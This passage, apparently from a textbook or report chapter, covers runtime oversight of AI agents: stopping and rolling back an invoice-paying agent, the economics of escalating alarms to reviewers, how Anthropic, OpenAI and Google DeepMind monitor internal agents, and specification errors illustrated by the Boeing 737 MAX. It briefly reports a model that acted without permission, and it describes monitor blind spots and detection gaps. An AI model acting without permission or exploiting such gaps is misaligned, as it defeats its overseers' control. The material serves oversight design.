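Könighofer and colleagues point out that an enforcement program cannot halt the environment. It must immediately either let the agent's action through or replace it with a safe one, because doing nothing also has consequences.

If an autopilot fails on the ground, the crew can switch off the engines, but in the air a backup controller has to keep the aircraft flying. Suppose an uncrewed aircraft has fuel for 40 minutes and is 25 minutes from the nearest runway. It can circle for at most 15 minutes while it waits for the operator to decide what to do. After that it must head for the runway, even without a decision.

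Stopping an office agent can also cause payment errors. To pay an invoice, the agent sends an instruction to the bank and then marks the invoice as paid. If the officer stops it between these two steps, the restarted agent finds the invoice still marked as unpaid and may pay it again. Reversing the steps does not help, because a stop between them would leave an unpaid invoice marked as paid.

A common remedy is to give every payment a unique number. After a restart the agent can safely repeat the instruction, because the bank recognises the number and ignores the duplicate. The program could instead let the agent finish the current payment before stopping, but this doesn't help if the officer wants to prevent that payment.

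Shutting down the agent also leaves its earlier instructions in force. If it has scheduled 30 transfers for the next morning, the bank will execute them unless someone cancels them there.

### Rollback and compensating actions

A rollback returns a system to an earlier saved state. The company can roll back its own supplier database, but not the bank's records or an email that a supplier has already read. In those cases it needs a compensating action, a new action that offsets the old one, such as asking for a refund or sending a correction.

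Neither can restore a safety property once the agent has violated it, so the monitor will still report "violated" even if the company recovers all the money two days later. A company that cares mainly about the money can add another rule, such as "any transfer made without approval must be back in the account within two days", although whether it can keep that rule depends on whoever received the money.

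The more steps there are to undo, the less likely it is that everything will work. If a task requires five compensating actions and each succeeds with probability 0.9, independently of the others, all five succeed with probability

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) measured rollback on simulated robots whose skills came as replaceable software modules. The researchers upgraded the modules over six rounds. When a new version misbehaved after activation, the program tried to restore the old one, and it succeeded in 79.8 per cent of these cases.

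Checking upgrades beforehand worked better. The checks included a trial in which the new module ran alongside the old one without controlling the robot, which revealed faults that isolated tests had missed. No unsafe version became active in any round with the checks, whereas the rate of unsafe activations rose to 60 per cent by the last round without them. Task success was 67.4 per cent with the checks, compared with 72.9 per cent without them.

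Qin and colleagues also check whether rollback will still work after the upgrade. For example, if a new version of the invoice agent stores its records in a different format, the old version may be unable to read them.

### Whether an operator's commands must pass the filter

Human operators can also break a specification. Abate and colleagues tested a program that replaces a human driver's unsafe commands. The driver used a game controller to steer a one-tenth-scale model race car. The specification, taken from the film *Back to the Future*, required the car to be going faster than 2 m/s when it passed a clock tower 2.54 m from the start.

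The car could avoid a violation by passing the tower fast enough or by stopping before it. The program treated a stop as safely possible while

v ≤ 1.66 − 0.69x,

where x is the distance covered in metres and v is the speed in metres per second. After one metre, for example, the limit was 0.97 m/s. The driver could exceed the limit only after sending a series of commands that the program had checked and found certain to take the car past the tower fast enough. The program stored this series as an escape route. It delayed every command by 250 milliseconds to gain time for the checks.

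In the trial that Abate and colleagues describe, the driver began with safe commands, and the car left the region from which it could stop. The safe response was then to keep going, but the driver sent commands that might have made the car pass the tower too slowly. The program applied the stored series instead, and the car passed fast enough. The trial shows that the method can work, but a single run with a model car on a straight track is not enough to estimate a failure rate.

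Abate and colleagues write the rule as (¬*Tower*) U (*Tower* ∧ *Fast*) and call it a safety property. Strictly, the rule needs "weak until" to be a safety property, as the transfer rule does, because this formula would also forbid the car from stopping permanently before the tower.

Abate and colleagues treat the driver as another controller whose effectiveness nobody can verify in advance. For the invoice agent, this approach would protect the company from a tired officer or a thief with the officer's password. It would also prevent the officer from handling a case that the rule's author had not foreseen. The designers of the F-16 system instead let the pilot interrupt any automatic recovery. Filtering may also add a delay. At 20 m/s, a car travels 5 m in 250 milliseconds.

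A company can handle each type of command differently. It could filter the officer's commands to pay, so that even the officer cannot send money to a blocked supplier. A command to hold a payment cannot break the transfer rule, so it can take effect at once, although a long hold may cause the payment to miss its deadline. A command to stop the agent should trigger a routine that brings the current payment to a safe point before the agent stops.

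### Pausing a whole deployment

When the same fault may affect every copy of an agent, intervening in one run is not enough. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access to a model during limited internal use, after observing failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed. The model was trained to work on long tasks. Persistence helps such a model solve difficult problems, but also gives it more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

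A pause prevents new actions only while it lasts, so any longer-term benefit depends on what the company changes before the restart. OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, worked to reduce the model's tendency to act without permission, and gave users a better view of the model's work and more control over it. It also added monitoring of the model's whole sequence of actions, which matters because a series of permitted actions can have a forbidden result, as with the split invoice. It then restored limited access.

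OpenAI's own assessment is that improving the model's results on these tests made it behave more safely in actual use. Tests based on past failures are most likely to prevent similar failures.

Pausing access does not necessarily pause training or testing. OpenAI acknowledges in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally also grow as the models become more capable, so it is strengthening its monitoring and containment at every stage of training.

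### Who authorises a restart

In Abate and colleagues' basic design, the backup controller keeps control permanently once it takes over. In a variant, the main controller regains control as soon as the system is back in a region where the backup can keep it safe. The main controller may fail again, but the guarantee still holds because the program continues to check every command. A person therefore does not need to approve the return to the main controller for the system to meet its specification.

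An automatic restart may not fix a fault in something the guarantee depends on, such as the labelling function or the world model. If the labelling function has mistaken an email for an approval, the restarted system will use the same function, which may make the same mistake. Someone has to find and correct the cause before the system restarts.

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (Ahn, 2026) proposes that an accountable person must authorise recovery after a safety stop. The proposed system includes an independently governed monitor, a gate that every action with outside consequences must pass, a controller that keeps the system in a safe state, and a hard-to-alter log of what happened. Ahn has not built or tested this system and claims no measured benefit.

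Requiring a person to authorise each restart makes sense when stops are rare and serious. If the monitor stops the invoice agent 40 times a day, the officer will soon approve restarts without much thought. A company could let the agent resume automatically after the program has blocked a single bad output, and require authorisation when the cause is unknown or a safeguard has failed.

The person who authorises the restart should be able to investigate the cause, and should not earn a bonus for fast payments. Before the restart, staff should compare the agent's list of payments with the bank's records to find missing or duplicated payments. They should also run the corrected system on the inputs that led to the stop. The agent can then start again with a low payment limit, which the company raises as evidence accumulates.

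The company also needs a deputy who can authorise the restart, and staff who can pay urgent invoices by hand. Without them, a stop intended to prevent one violation may cause the company to miss the 30-day deadline on dozens of other invoices if the person who normally authorises restarts is on holiday.

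## Which events should reach a person

*Escalation* means passing a decision from the automatic monitor to a person. Every approval, handover and restart that needs a person takes staff time, and even an accurate monitor can raise more alarms than the staff can read, so a company has to limit which events it escalates.

Suppose a company's invoice agents together take 1,000 actions an hour, one of which breaks a rule. The monitor catches 99 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other actions. In an average hour it raises

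1 × 0.99 + 999 × 0.02 = 0.99 + 19.98 ≈ 21 alarms.

Only 0.99 of those 20.97 alarms, or about 5 per cent, are real. If a reviewer (an operator who examines escalated cases) spends three minutes on each alarm, one hour's alarms take 63 minutes to read.

Most alarms are false because honest actions far outnumber violations, so catching more violations would not shorten the queue. Halving the rate of false flags to 1 per cent would leave 11 alarms, or 33 minutes of work. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor could flag only about one honest action in 1,000.

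Delays start well before the reviewer runs out of time, because alarms sometimes arrive close together. If they arrive at random and each takes exactly three minutes, the average wait before a review begins is

3ρ / (2(1 − ρ)) minutes,

where ρ is the share of the hour that the reviewer is busy. With 10 alarms an hour the wait is 1.5 minutes, and with 18 it is 13.5 minutes. At 21 the backlog simply grows.

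Computer security teams already have this problem. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) report in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and that 71 per cent of staff in security operations centres experience burnout. They add that reviewing an AI agent's decision can require expertise in the relevant field. When a bank's agent turns away a new client, for example, the reviewer has to judge whether the decision was defensible or discriminatory, and three minutes may be far too little time.

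### When a review is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that an action is a violation, c the probability that the reviewer recognises it as one, L the loss that stopping it would prevent, and C the cost of the review, including any delay. If the action goes ahead unreviewed, the expected loss is pL. With a review, the expected cost is C + p(1 − c)L. The review is therefore worthwhile when

p × c × L > C.

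Suppose a reviewer costs $60 an hour, so a three-minute review costs $3, and the reviewer recognises 80 per cent of the violations among the alarms. An average alarm has p = 0.047, so it is worth reviewing if the loss at stake is more than about $80. The monitor misses 0.01 violations an hour among the 979 actions that raise no alarm, so p for each of those actions is about one in 98,000. Reviewing one of them is worthwhile only if the loss at stake is more than about $367,000.

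L can be much smaller than the payment. If a supplier would return a mistaken $14,200 payment within a week, L is little more than the cost of asking for it back. If a reviewer approves everything, c = 0 and every escalation wastes money.

The software can also block an action without asking anyone. If blocking an honest payment costs B, the expected cost of blocking is (1 − p)B, and a review is cheaper than blocking when

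C + p(1 − c)L < (1 − p)B.

For a loss of $1,000, and a reviewer who never stops an honest payment, the two conditions give these ranges for p:

| Cost of blocking an honest payment | Release | Ask a person | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 (a late fee) | below 0.4% | 0.4% to 7.7% | above 7.7% |
| $500 (an idle production line) | below 0.4% | 0.4% to 71% | above 71% |

The program can block most suspicious payments itself when a wrong block costs only a late fee, but consulting a person is worthwhile in many more cases when a wrong block is expensive.

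### When more alarms make reviewers miss more

These calculations treat c as fixed, but people miss more when they have more to check and less of it is wrong. An extra alarm therefore has a hidden cost, because it lowers the reviewer's catch rate for all the other alarms. Let c(n) be the catch rate at n alarms an hour, and S the total of p × L over the alarms that the reviewer already receives. One more alarm is worth sending when

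p × c(n + 1) × L > C + [c(n) − c(n + 1)] × S.

Suppose the catch rate is 0.9 − 0.02n, so it falls by two percentage points with each alarm, and every violation would cost $1,000. The company can rank its 21 alarms by risk, and the top ten contain 90 per cent of the violations that the monitor flags. This gives two options:

| Alarms sent per hour | Violations among them | Catch rate | Violations caught |
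|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.99 | 48% | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 70% | 0.62 |

The reviewer catches about 30 per cent more violations by reading fewer than half the alarms. Sending an eleventh alarm would cost $3 of the reviewer's time and about $18 in violations missed elsewhere, so it is worthwhile only if p is above 3 per cent. For the lower-ranked alarms, p averages 0.9 per cent, which is too low to justify sending them, although it exceeds the 0.4 per cent that the simple rule requires here.

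The slope of two points per alarm is an assumption. A company can measure its own slope by planting test cases in both busy and quiet hours. It must also decide what to do with the 11 alarms that no person reads, since releasing those payments lets through about one violation every ten hours.

### What each trigger misses

A company seldom knows p and L for each action, so it escalates on simpler signs.

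| Trigger | What reaches the reviewer | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Definite violation | Clear breaches, most of which a program can block alone | Anything the rule leaves out, and breaches behind a wrong label |
| Undecided verdict | Almost every step of every open invoice | Invoices that a false *auth* has already closed |
| Low labelling confidence | Ambiguous messages | Confident mistakes |
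| Irreversible action | Transfers, deletions, emails to outsiders | Damage that builds up through reversible steps |
| Value above a threshold | Large payments | Split invoices, and harm without a price |
| Random sampling | Mostly honest payments | Nearly all rare violations |

The monitor can block a definite violation of the transfer rule without human judgement, though a person may have to find out why the agent attempted it. An undecided verdict is too common to be a trigger by itself, because most open invoices are only waiting for approval. It becomes a useful trigger when the action is also irreversible, for example when the agent is about to send a large transfer and the labelling function cannot determine whether anyone has approved it.

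If the labelling function is well calibrated, its confidence gives an estimate of p. For example, if it gives a 60 per cent probability that "fine by me if Dana is happy" is an approval, the payment has a 40 per cent chance of being a violation. Value and irreversibility are rough substitutes for L. A trigger based on L alone wastes reviews on large routine payments to known suppliers, while one based on p alone wastes them on doubtful messages about trivial sums. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a letter in The Business Times by Wei You Pan, a technology executive at the database company MongoDB, gives the better example of a large transfer to a new counterparty, which combines both quantities because the size raises L and the unfamiliar recipient raises p.

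Both quantities can change within an hour. If a thief takes over a supplier's mailbox, every invoice from that supplier becomes more suspect, and the threshold for asking a person should fall at once. Banks may not be ready to adjust an agent's limits so quickly. When Pan raised the idea, a senior figure at a global bank called it a difficult question that needed more analysis.

Random sampling catches few violations, but it can reveal what the other triggers miss. Suppose the monitor catches only half of all violations, not 99 per cent. A reviewer who samples ten unflagged actions an hour, and recognises every violation among them, will find one about every 196 hours, or roughly every five working weeks. If the monitor does catch 99 per cent, the reviewer will need nearly 10,000 hours to find one. Staff can review the samples after the payments have gone out, so the review doesn't delay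 them.

### Automatic first-stage review

A company can place another program, usually a language model, between the monitor and the reviewer to examine each alarm and pass on only the serious ones. Suppose this filter dismisses 90 per cent of the false alarms and passes on 95 per cent of the real ones. The reviewer then receives about three alarms an hour, a third of them real, and needs nine minutes to read them. The monitor and this filter together still catch 94 per cent of violations.

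The same arrangement saves computing costs. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic's classifiers for policy violations once added 23 per cent to the cost of running its models. Anthropic cut this to about 1 per cent by running a light check on all traffic and the expensive analysis only on the small share that the light check flags. With a light check that costs 0.5 per cent and flags 2 per cent of the traffic, for example, the total would be

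0.5% + 0.02 × 23% ≈ 1%.

The first-stage reviewer may share the agent's errors, especially if both run on the same model. A forged email that convinces the agent will probably convince a copy of it too. Suppose half of all violations come from misunderstandings that the two models share, and the first-stage reviewer clears them all. The programs then catch 47 per cent of violations. The person still receives two or three alarms an hour, so they can't easily tell from the queue that anything is wrong.

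A model from another developer may share fewer errors. Different information probably helps more, because a program that looks up who owns the bank account does not depend on how anyone reads the email. The company should also have people sample the alarms that the first stage clears. In the example, one in 36 of these is a violation, so a reviewer who checks one an hour will find a violation about once per working week on average. Sampling actions that never raised an alarm would find violations far less often.

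Automatic review can also find bugs that earlier checks missed. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* cites a retrospective analysis that found such review would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's claude.ai service. The analysis does not cover new faults in code that the reviewing model itself wrote.

### What AI developers publish

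People could not review every action that AI agents take at Anthropic. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform in August 2026. Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions from that month. At ten seconds each, approving them would have taken about 17,000 full-time staff. Instead, an online monitor checks every action before it takes effect, usually within seconds. It blocked about one in 47,000 of the analysed decisions, or nearly 700 a day.

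An offline monitor examines the agents' work afterwards. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the monitor flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review and that about 50 of the highest-priority cases go to people. Mint describes the intermediate review as automated. At three minutes each, the 100,000 transcripts would occupy 125 full-time reviewers, while the 50 cases would take one person two and a half hours, or longer if they are complicated.

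People therefore see one in 2,000 flagged transcripts. This saves an impressive amount of labour, but the number of missed cases is unknown. If one in 1,000 of the transcripts that never reach a person contained a serious violation, people would miss 100 a week, twice as many cases as they see. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work.

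OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents after they finish. AiNews describes a system that assigns each interaction a severity level within 30 minutes and alerts safety and security staff to possible anomalies. The system covered tens of millions of runs in about five months. Around 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts that required human review, according to LLMBase, which works out at six or seven a day. A review half an hour later cannot stop a transfer, and OpenAI plans to move towards blocking actions before they take effect.

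Google DeepMind (2026) proposes matching the response to the threat. Its prototype reviews coding agents' work afterwards and escalates findings to people, but the plan is to block the most dangerous actions, such as major cyber attacks, in real time. The proposal also includes stricter detection for models that are better at evading it and stricter prevention for models that are more capable of carrying out an attack.

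GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by a research organisation that studies AI governance, argues that outsiders cannot judge from the published information whether offline monitoring at Anthropic or OpenAI works. Both companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are invented transcripts of an agent doing harm. Anthropic reports how often the monitor flags these transcripts, but later filters may discard them before a person sees them. Suppose the monitor flags 95 per cent of attacks, the next filter keeps 80 per cent of those, and reviewers act on 80 per cent of what they receive. The whole chain then catches

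0.95 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 61 per cent.

If a tenth of the agents' work bypasses the monitor, the figure drops to 55 per cent. GovAI therefore asks companies to report the share of outputs they monitor, the share of synthetic attacks that reach a person, the share of those that reviewers then escalate, and the time from attack to detection. It adds that these measures are informative only if the synthetic attacks resemble real ones.

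Detection can take months. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search in which Anthropic found a January incident only in August. Anthropic flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review and used its own models to investigate. Reading the flagged transcripts at three minutes each would have taken one person 460,000 hours, or about 230 years of full-time work.

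### Singapore's framework and the cost of review in banks

In July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's financial regulator, published the Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR) framework, which it developed with banks and financial technology companies. SAFR covers agents that act by themselves, for example by initiating payments, submitting trading orders or approving credit. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*, the reasoning is that such agents act too fast for people to intervene in practice, so institutions need real-time safeguards to keep the agents within preset limits.

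According to Fintech News Singapore, SAFR describes how an institution can authorise an agent's actions, trigger human review and record decisions, all before the action takes place. For the invoice agent, this means checking the $14,200 transfer at the gate, where a reviewer can still stop it. Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, so it does not oblige a bank to escalate anything. Pan writes that MAS, in separate guidelines on AI risk, urges institutions to apply controls in proportion to their risk exposure.

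Banks also have a financial reason to be selective. Pan cites an estimate by the consulting firm McKinsey that human oversight made up 70 to 75 per cent of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent, compared with 20 to 25 per cent for the language model's computation. On those figures, halving the reviews would save more than a third of the total, while halving the price of computation would save at most an eighth. The estimate covers only one kind of agent, and Pan notes that other workflows will differ. Pan's employer sells software to companies that build agents.

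A similar constraint has appeared in software development. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as its models write more of the code.

### Measuring whether a checkpoint works

The number of alarms a reviewer reads measures effort. A company needs four other figures to measure what that effort achieves.

| Measure | How to obtain it | What can distort it |
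|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | Plant test cases and follow each to the final decision | The planted cases are easier than real ones |
| Actions changed | Compare what the agent proposed with what went out, then check which changes were right | The reviewer stops many honest payments |
| Delay | Record the time from alarm to decision, including the slowest tenth | Backlogs disappear in the average |
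| Missed cases | Sample unflagged actions and cleared alarms | The person who checks the sample shares the reviewer's blind spots |

The first figure gives the checkpoint's value in money. With the original 21 alarms and a reviewer who recognises 80 per cent of violations, a loss of $1,000 per violation means that the checkpoint prevents

0.99 × 0.8 × $1,000 ≈ $790

an hour for $63 of the reviewer's time. If each violation would cost only $50, it prevents about $40 and loses money. Pan accepts that a bank may keep a checkpoint for audit or accountability even if the reviewer rarely intervenes, but says that the bank should be able to explain which risk it controls.

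Missed cases are the hardest to count because nobody has a list of them. One method comes from ecology, where researchers estimate an animal population from the overlap between two catches. Suppose two reviewers check the same payments separately. One finds 30 violations, the other finds 24, and 20 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found two-thirds of the first one's violations, so the 24 are probably about two-thirds of the total, which makes 36. Together they found 34, so they missed about two.

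This works only if the reviewers' errors are independent. OpenAI's monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, so by the same arithmetic it would miss nothing. GovAI objects that this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. A monitor could then match all their reports and still miss every subtle case.

A company can also test the checkpoint directly by releasing a random 5 per cent of flagged low-value payments without review and comparing the losses with those from the rest. At 21 alarms an hour, this gives about 170 unreviewed cases in a 160-hour month, around eight of them fraudulent. The test is cheap for payments under $50, but fraud losses would be too high for large payments, so the company has to rely on planted cases for those.

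## When the specification is wrong

A company can catch every violation of its specification and still lose money, because the specification may permit harm or forbid the right action. A monitor cannot detect such a mistake by itself, since it only checks the system's behavior against the specification. A person has to notice the mistake, and someone with authority has to correct it.

### Four kinds of error

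The invoice agent's rules can fail in four ways:

| Error | Example | What the monitor reports |
|---|---|---|
| A missing rule | After a forged email about new bank details, the agent pays a $9,000 bill into a fraudster's account | Nothing, because the transfer rule starts at $10,000 |
| A rule too strict for an unforeseen case | The gate holds a $12,000 repair bill while the only approver is on a plane | "Undecided", as for any invoice awaiting approval |
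| A measurable stand-in that departs from what the company meant | On day 29 the agent sends a payment to an account that the supplier has closed, and the bank returns it | "Satisfied", because *paid* becomes true when the agent sends the instruction |
| A correct rule with false observations | The officer approves invoice 4471, but the approval page records 4417 | "Satisfied" for 4417, which nobody approved, and "violated" if the agent pays 4471 |

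Only the mixed-up invoice number can cause an alarm, and that alarm concerns the payment that the officer did approve.

Staff can tell a bad rule from a bad observation by correcting the facts in the log and running the monitor again. When the invoice number is corrected, the monitor flags the payment of invoice 4417 as a violation, so the rule was sound and the log was wrong. The log entry for the $9,000 bill is already accurate, but the monitor still raises no alarm, so the specification is wrong.

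The company can fix most of these errors once it knows about them. It can write a rule about changed bank details, appoint a deputy approver, and count an invoice as paid only when the money has arrived. But it can't always find a better stand-in for facts such as *auth*, which records only a click.

Some errors are discovered much sooner than others. A repair firm whose payment was wrongly blocked will phone within hours, whereas a fraudulent payment may go unnoticed until the real supplier sends a reminder weeks later. A company that changes its rules only after complaints will hear more about good payments it blocked than bad ones it allowed, and its specification will gradually become too permissive.

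### The Boeing 737 MAX accidents

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after automatic software repeatedly pushed their noses down while the pilots tried to raise them. All 346 people on board died. According to the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), the MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and further forward. Near a stall and in some hard manoeuvres, these engines made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) rose above a threshold, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down.

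One MCAS activation could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees per second, over about nine seconds. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with trim switches on the control wheel. Five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS moved the stabilizer again if the measured angle of attack was still too high. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors.

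The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) uses flight recorder data to describe the flights. On the Lion Air flight from Jakarta, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. After the crew retracted the flaps, the stabilizer moved nose-down for ten seconds. The pilots corrected it, and five seconds later it moved again. In the last phase of the flight, this happened more than 20 times in six minutes, and the pilots did not fully correct the last few movements. According to Indonesian findings reproduced by the Aviation Safety Network, a repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor and nobody had noticed.

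Another crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. The captain used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabilizer's motor from all electric commands, reconnected it, saw the problem return almost at once, and disconnected it again. The crew then trimmed by hand and landed safely. But the aircraft's log contained no record that a stall warning had shaken the control column continuously, or that the crew had used the runaway stabilizer checklist. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian report, concludes that these omissions made it harder for the mechanics and the next crew to respond correctly (reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives).

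After one of the two crews that had met the fault crashed, the FAA concluded from the other crew's safe landing that an average crew could identify and handle the fault, and it ordered crews to follow a revised procedure. Four months later, on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, the captain's sensor reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the other sensor's. After two automatic stabilizer movements, the crew apparently used the cutout switches. The stabilizer was still too far nose-down, and the switches had also disconnected the electric trim that pilots normally use to correct it. The recorder shows two brief electric trim inputs about 32 seconds before impact, so the motor had apparently been reconnected. Five seconds after those inputs, the stabilizer moved nose-down again and the aircraft began its final dive.

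Investigators still disagree about parts of the second accident. The NTSB (2022) published its comments separately because Ethiopia's final report had omitted them. It attributes the false reading to an impact, most likely with a bird. The French investigation agency, the BEA (2023), agrees that MCAS contributed, but thinks further analysis of the crew's performance before MCAS activated would yield other safety lessons.

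### How the fault passed Boeing's checks

Engineers had raised the problem years earlier, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff. In December 2015 one engineer asked whether a single sensor failure could affect MCAS. In June 2016 a test pilot found that MCAS kept counteracting his trim, and an engineer asked what would happen if the sensor were faulty. A colleague replied, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down at once. The notes of a review meeting a week later record "No real requirement violation" and no need for a redesign to handle a faulty sensor.

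Boeing required in writing that MCAS "shall not have any objectionable interaction with the piloting of the airplane". The committee's staff conclude that MCAS failed this requirement in both accidents. But "objectionable" has no exact meaning, so the engineers at the meeting could reasonably disagree about whether a particular interaction violated the requirement.

The electronics could not detect the false readings either. According to the FAA, the unit that processes the sensor's signal labels a reading "valid" unless it finds an electrical fault. A bent or miscalibrated sensor has an intact circuit, so the unit labels its wrong angle "valid" too.

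Boeing relied on the pilots to deal with any failure and assumed they would do so within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its pilots took more than ten seconds and called the result "catastrophic". According to the NTSB, Boeing's later simulator tests reproduced the stabilizer's movement but left out the warnings that a faulty sensor also causes, such as the shaking control column and the airspeed and altitude alerts.

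### What the accidents show about override authority

The pilots could overrule MCAS, but they had to do so repeatedly because the software resumed after five seconds. The cutout switches provided a lasting override but also disabled the pilots' own electric trim. To choose the right override, the pilots also had to recognise which system was moving the stabilizer. Boeing had asked to remove references to MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA had agreed, though the NTSB points out that Boeing informed airlines about MCAS after the first accident.

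An override should therefore disable only the faulty function and last until the operator cancels it. Even so, the FAA chose not to depend on an override and required the aircraft to stay safe after any foreseeable stabilizer failure, regardless of how quickly the crew carried out the emergency procedure. The revised MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees, a limit that both accident flights far exceeded. It activates only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and it stops while the pilots can still control the aircraft with the column alone.

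The comparison with an AI system has limits. MCAS was a fixed control law that always responded to the same readings in the same way, but a language model may get around a rule in a way nobody has seen before. The pilots had seconds to act, while a finance officer can usually hold a payment. MCAS also had no formal specification, although one might not have helped. A monitor that used the same faulty sensor to check the rule "move the nose down only when the angle of attack is high" would have passed every automatic movement on both flights. To catch the fault, engineers would have needed to include the second sensor in the rule, which they could also have done in plain English.

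### With or without an override

If nobody can override the transfer rule, the company's production line stands idle until the officer's plane lands. If somebody can, a careless or deceived person may release a forged invoice. An override also weakens what the company can prove. With *over* for "someone has used the override", the agent now follows the rule

(¬*pay* U (*auth* ∨ *over*)) ∨ □¬*pay*,

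which no longer guarantees that anyone approved the payment.

Let q be the share of blocked payments that the rule blocks by mistake. The operator releases a share a of those, and also releases a share e of the payments that the rule was right to block. If a mistaken block costs G and a mistaken release costs H, the override saves money on average when

q × a × G > (1 − q) × e × H.

Suppose 5 per cent of blocked payments are blocked by mistake, an operator releases 80 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the rest, and each wrong release costs $14,200. The table shows the average gain and loss per blocked payment, and what happens if two people must agree.

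| Who must agree | Gain if a mistaken block costs $500 | Gain if it costs $50,000 | Loss from wrong releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $20 | $2,000 | $1,349 |
| Two people with independent errors | $16 | $1,600 | $135 |
| Two people who share half their wrong releases | $16 | $1,600 | $675 |

In these cases, the company should allow an override to avoid a $50,000 stoppage but not a $500 delay. The real loss may be higher than these figures, because a fraudster who knows that urgent bills qualify for an override will send an urgent bill.

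### Four ways to limit the damage

Approval by two people works well only if they make different mistakes. Two officers who read the same forged email may both believe it, so the second should check something else, for instance by phoning the supplier. Two approvers are also harder to find than one, which is a drawback when the original problem was that nobody was available.

The company can also make a few rules impossible to override. The best candidates are simple rules for which a mistaken block does little harm but a mistaken release does a lot, such as "never pay a supplier on the blocked list". Ahn proposes a similar order for deciding where to use AI, which is to first exclude every use that violates people's minimum rights, whatever its benefits, and only then weigh the benefits and drawbacks of the rest. The company still needs a procedure for amending these rules, because the blocked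 list may include an honest supplier by mistake. That procedure should be separate from the payment run and its deadlines.

A time-limited exception suits the repair bill. A deputy could permit one payment of up to $12,000 to the repair firm until six o'clock, when the ordinary rule would automatically return. This limits the damage from a bad exception, but the automatic return is dangerous if the fault persists. In effect, the trim switches on the 737 MAX gave the pilots an exception that expired after five seconds. An exception should expire only if it is safe to enforce the ordinary rule again, which is usually the case when the rule only holds a payment. If staff keep granting the same exception, the company should change the rule.

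Falling back to a weaker specification means giving up some requirements to keep others. One specification is weaker than another if it accepts every run that the other accepts, and some more. Normally the invoice agent must meet both the transfer rule and the 30-day deadline. If staff suspect that the labelling function is misreading approvals, they can drop the deadline and hold all large payments until someone has checked them.

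The revised MCAS does something similar when the sensors disagree, and the aircraft then flies without the extra column force that MCAS normally provides. Boeing and the FAA tested the aircraft's stall behaviour with and without the system and found that it complied both ways. A fallback needs this kind of testing in advance and a reliable sign of when to use it. A fallback does not help if the error is in a rule that the company keeps.

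### Repairing a monitor with operator feedback

Every exception is also evidence about the specification, and *Combining Runtime Monitoring and Machine Learning with Human Feedback* (Lukina, 2023) proposes a way to use it. Lukina notes that a monitor may not detect anything beyond its specification. She suggests approximating a learned controller with a simpler, readable model, such as a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of simple tests. The monitor uses this model to check the controller and reports violations to operators. After they inspect a failure and perhaps repair the system, the specification may change, and the monitor should adapt to it. For neural networks, Lukina suggests active learning, in which a program selects the most informative cases for a person to label.

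A decision tree might show that the invoice agent pays any bill under $10,000 with a valid order number, whatever the bank account. An officer who read the tree could spot this gap before a fraudster did. If the company learned of it only from the $9,000 fraud, the program could ask the officer about similar past invoices and learn to recognise a change of account. Staff could then add the rule "no payment to a changed account until someone has phoned the supplier".

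Lukina's paper is a one-page proposal without experiments, so it is unclear how well this works. Bad feedback is a risk. If the officer labels a forged change of account as genuine, the monitor will learn to accept similar forgeries. A second person should check labels that make the monitor more permissive.

The company can also try a new rule on old logs before adopting it. If 300 of last year's 10,000 invoices involved a changed account and each phone call takes five minutes, the rule will require about 25 hours of calls a year.

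### Changing a rule during a run

When the company changes a rule, the agent is usually in the middle of something. Suppose it shortens the payment deadline from 30 days to 14, and one invoice has gone unpaid for the 20 days since it arrived. The monitor's remaining formula for that invoice is ◇≤9 *paid*, so the agent has until day 30. The company can apply the new deadline in three ways:

| The 14 days run | Deadline for the open invoice | Consequence |
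|---|---|---|
| from the invoice's arrival | Day 14 | The monitor reports a violation at once, and the agent can do nothing about it |
| from the day after the change | Day 35 | A stricter rule gives the agent five extra days |
| for new invoices only | Day 30 | The monitor has to apply both rules for a while |

Applying the new deadline only to new invoices is usually best, but the company has to choose this explicitly.

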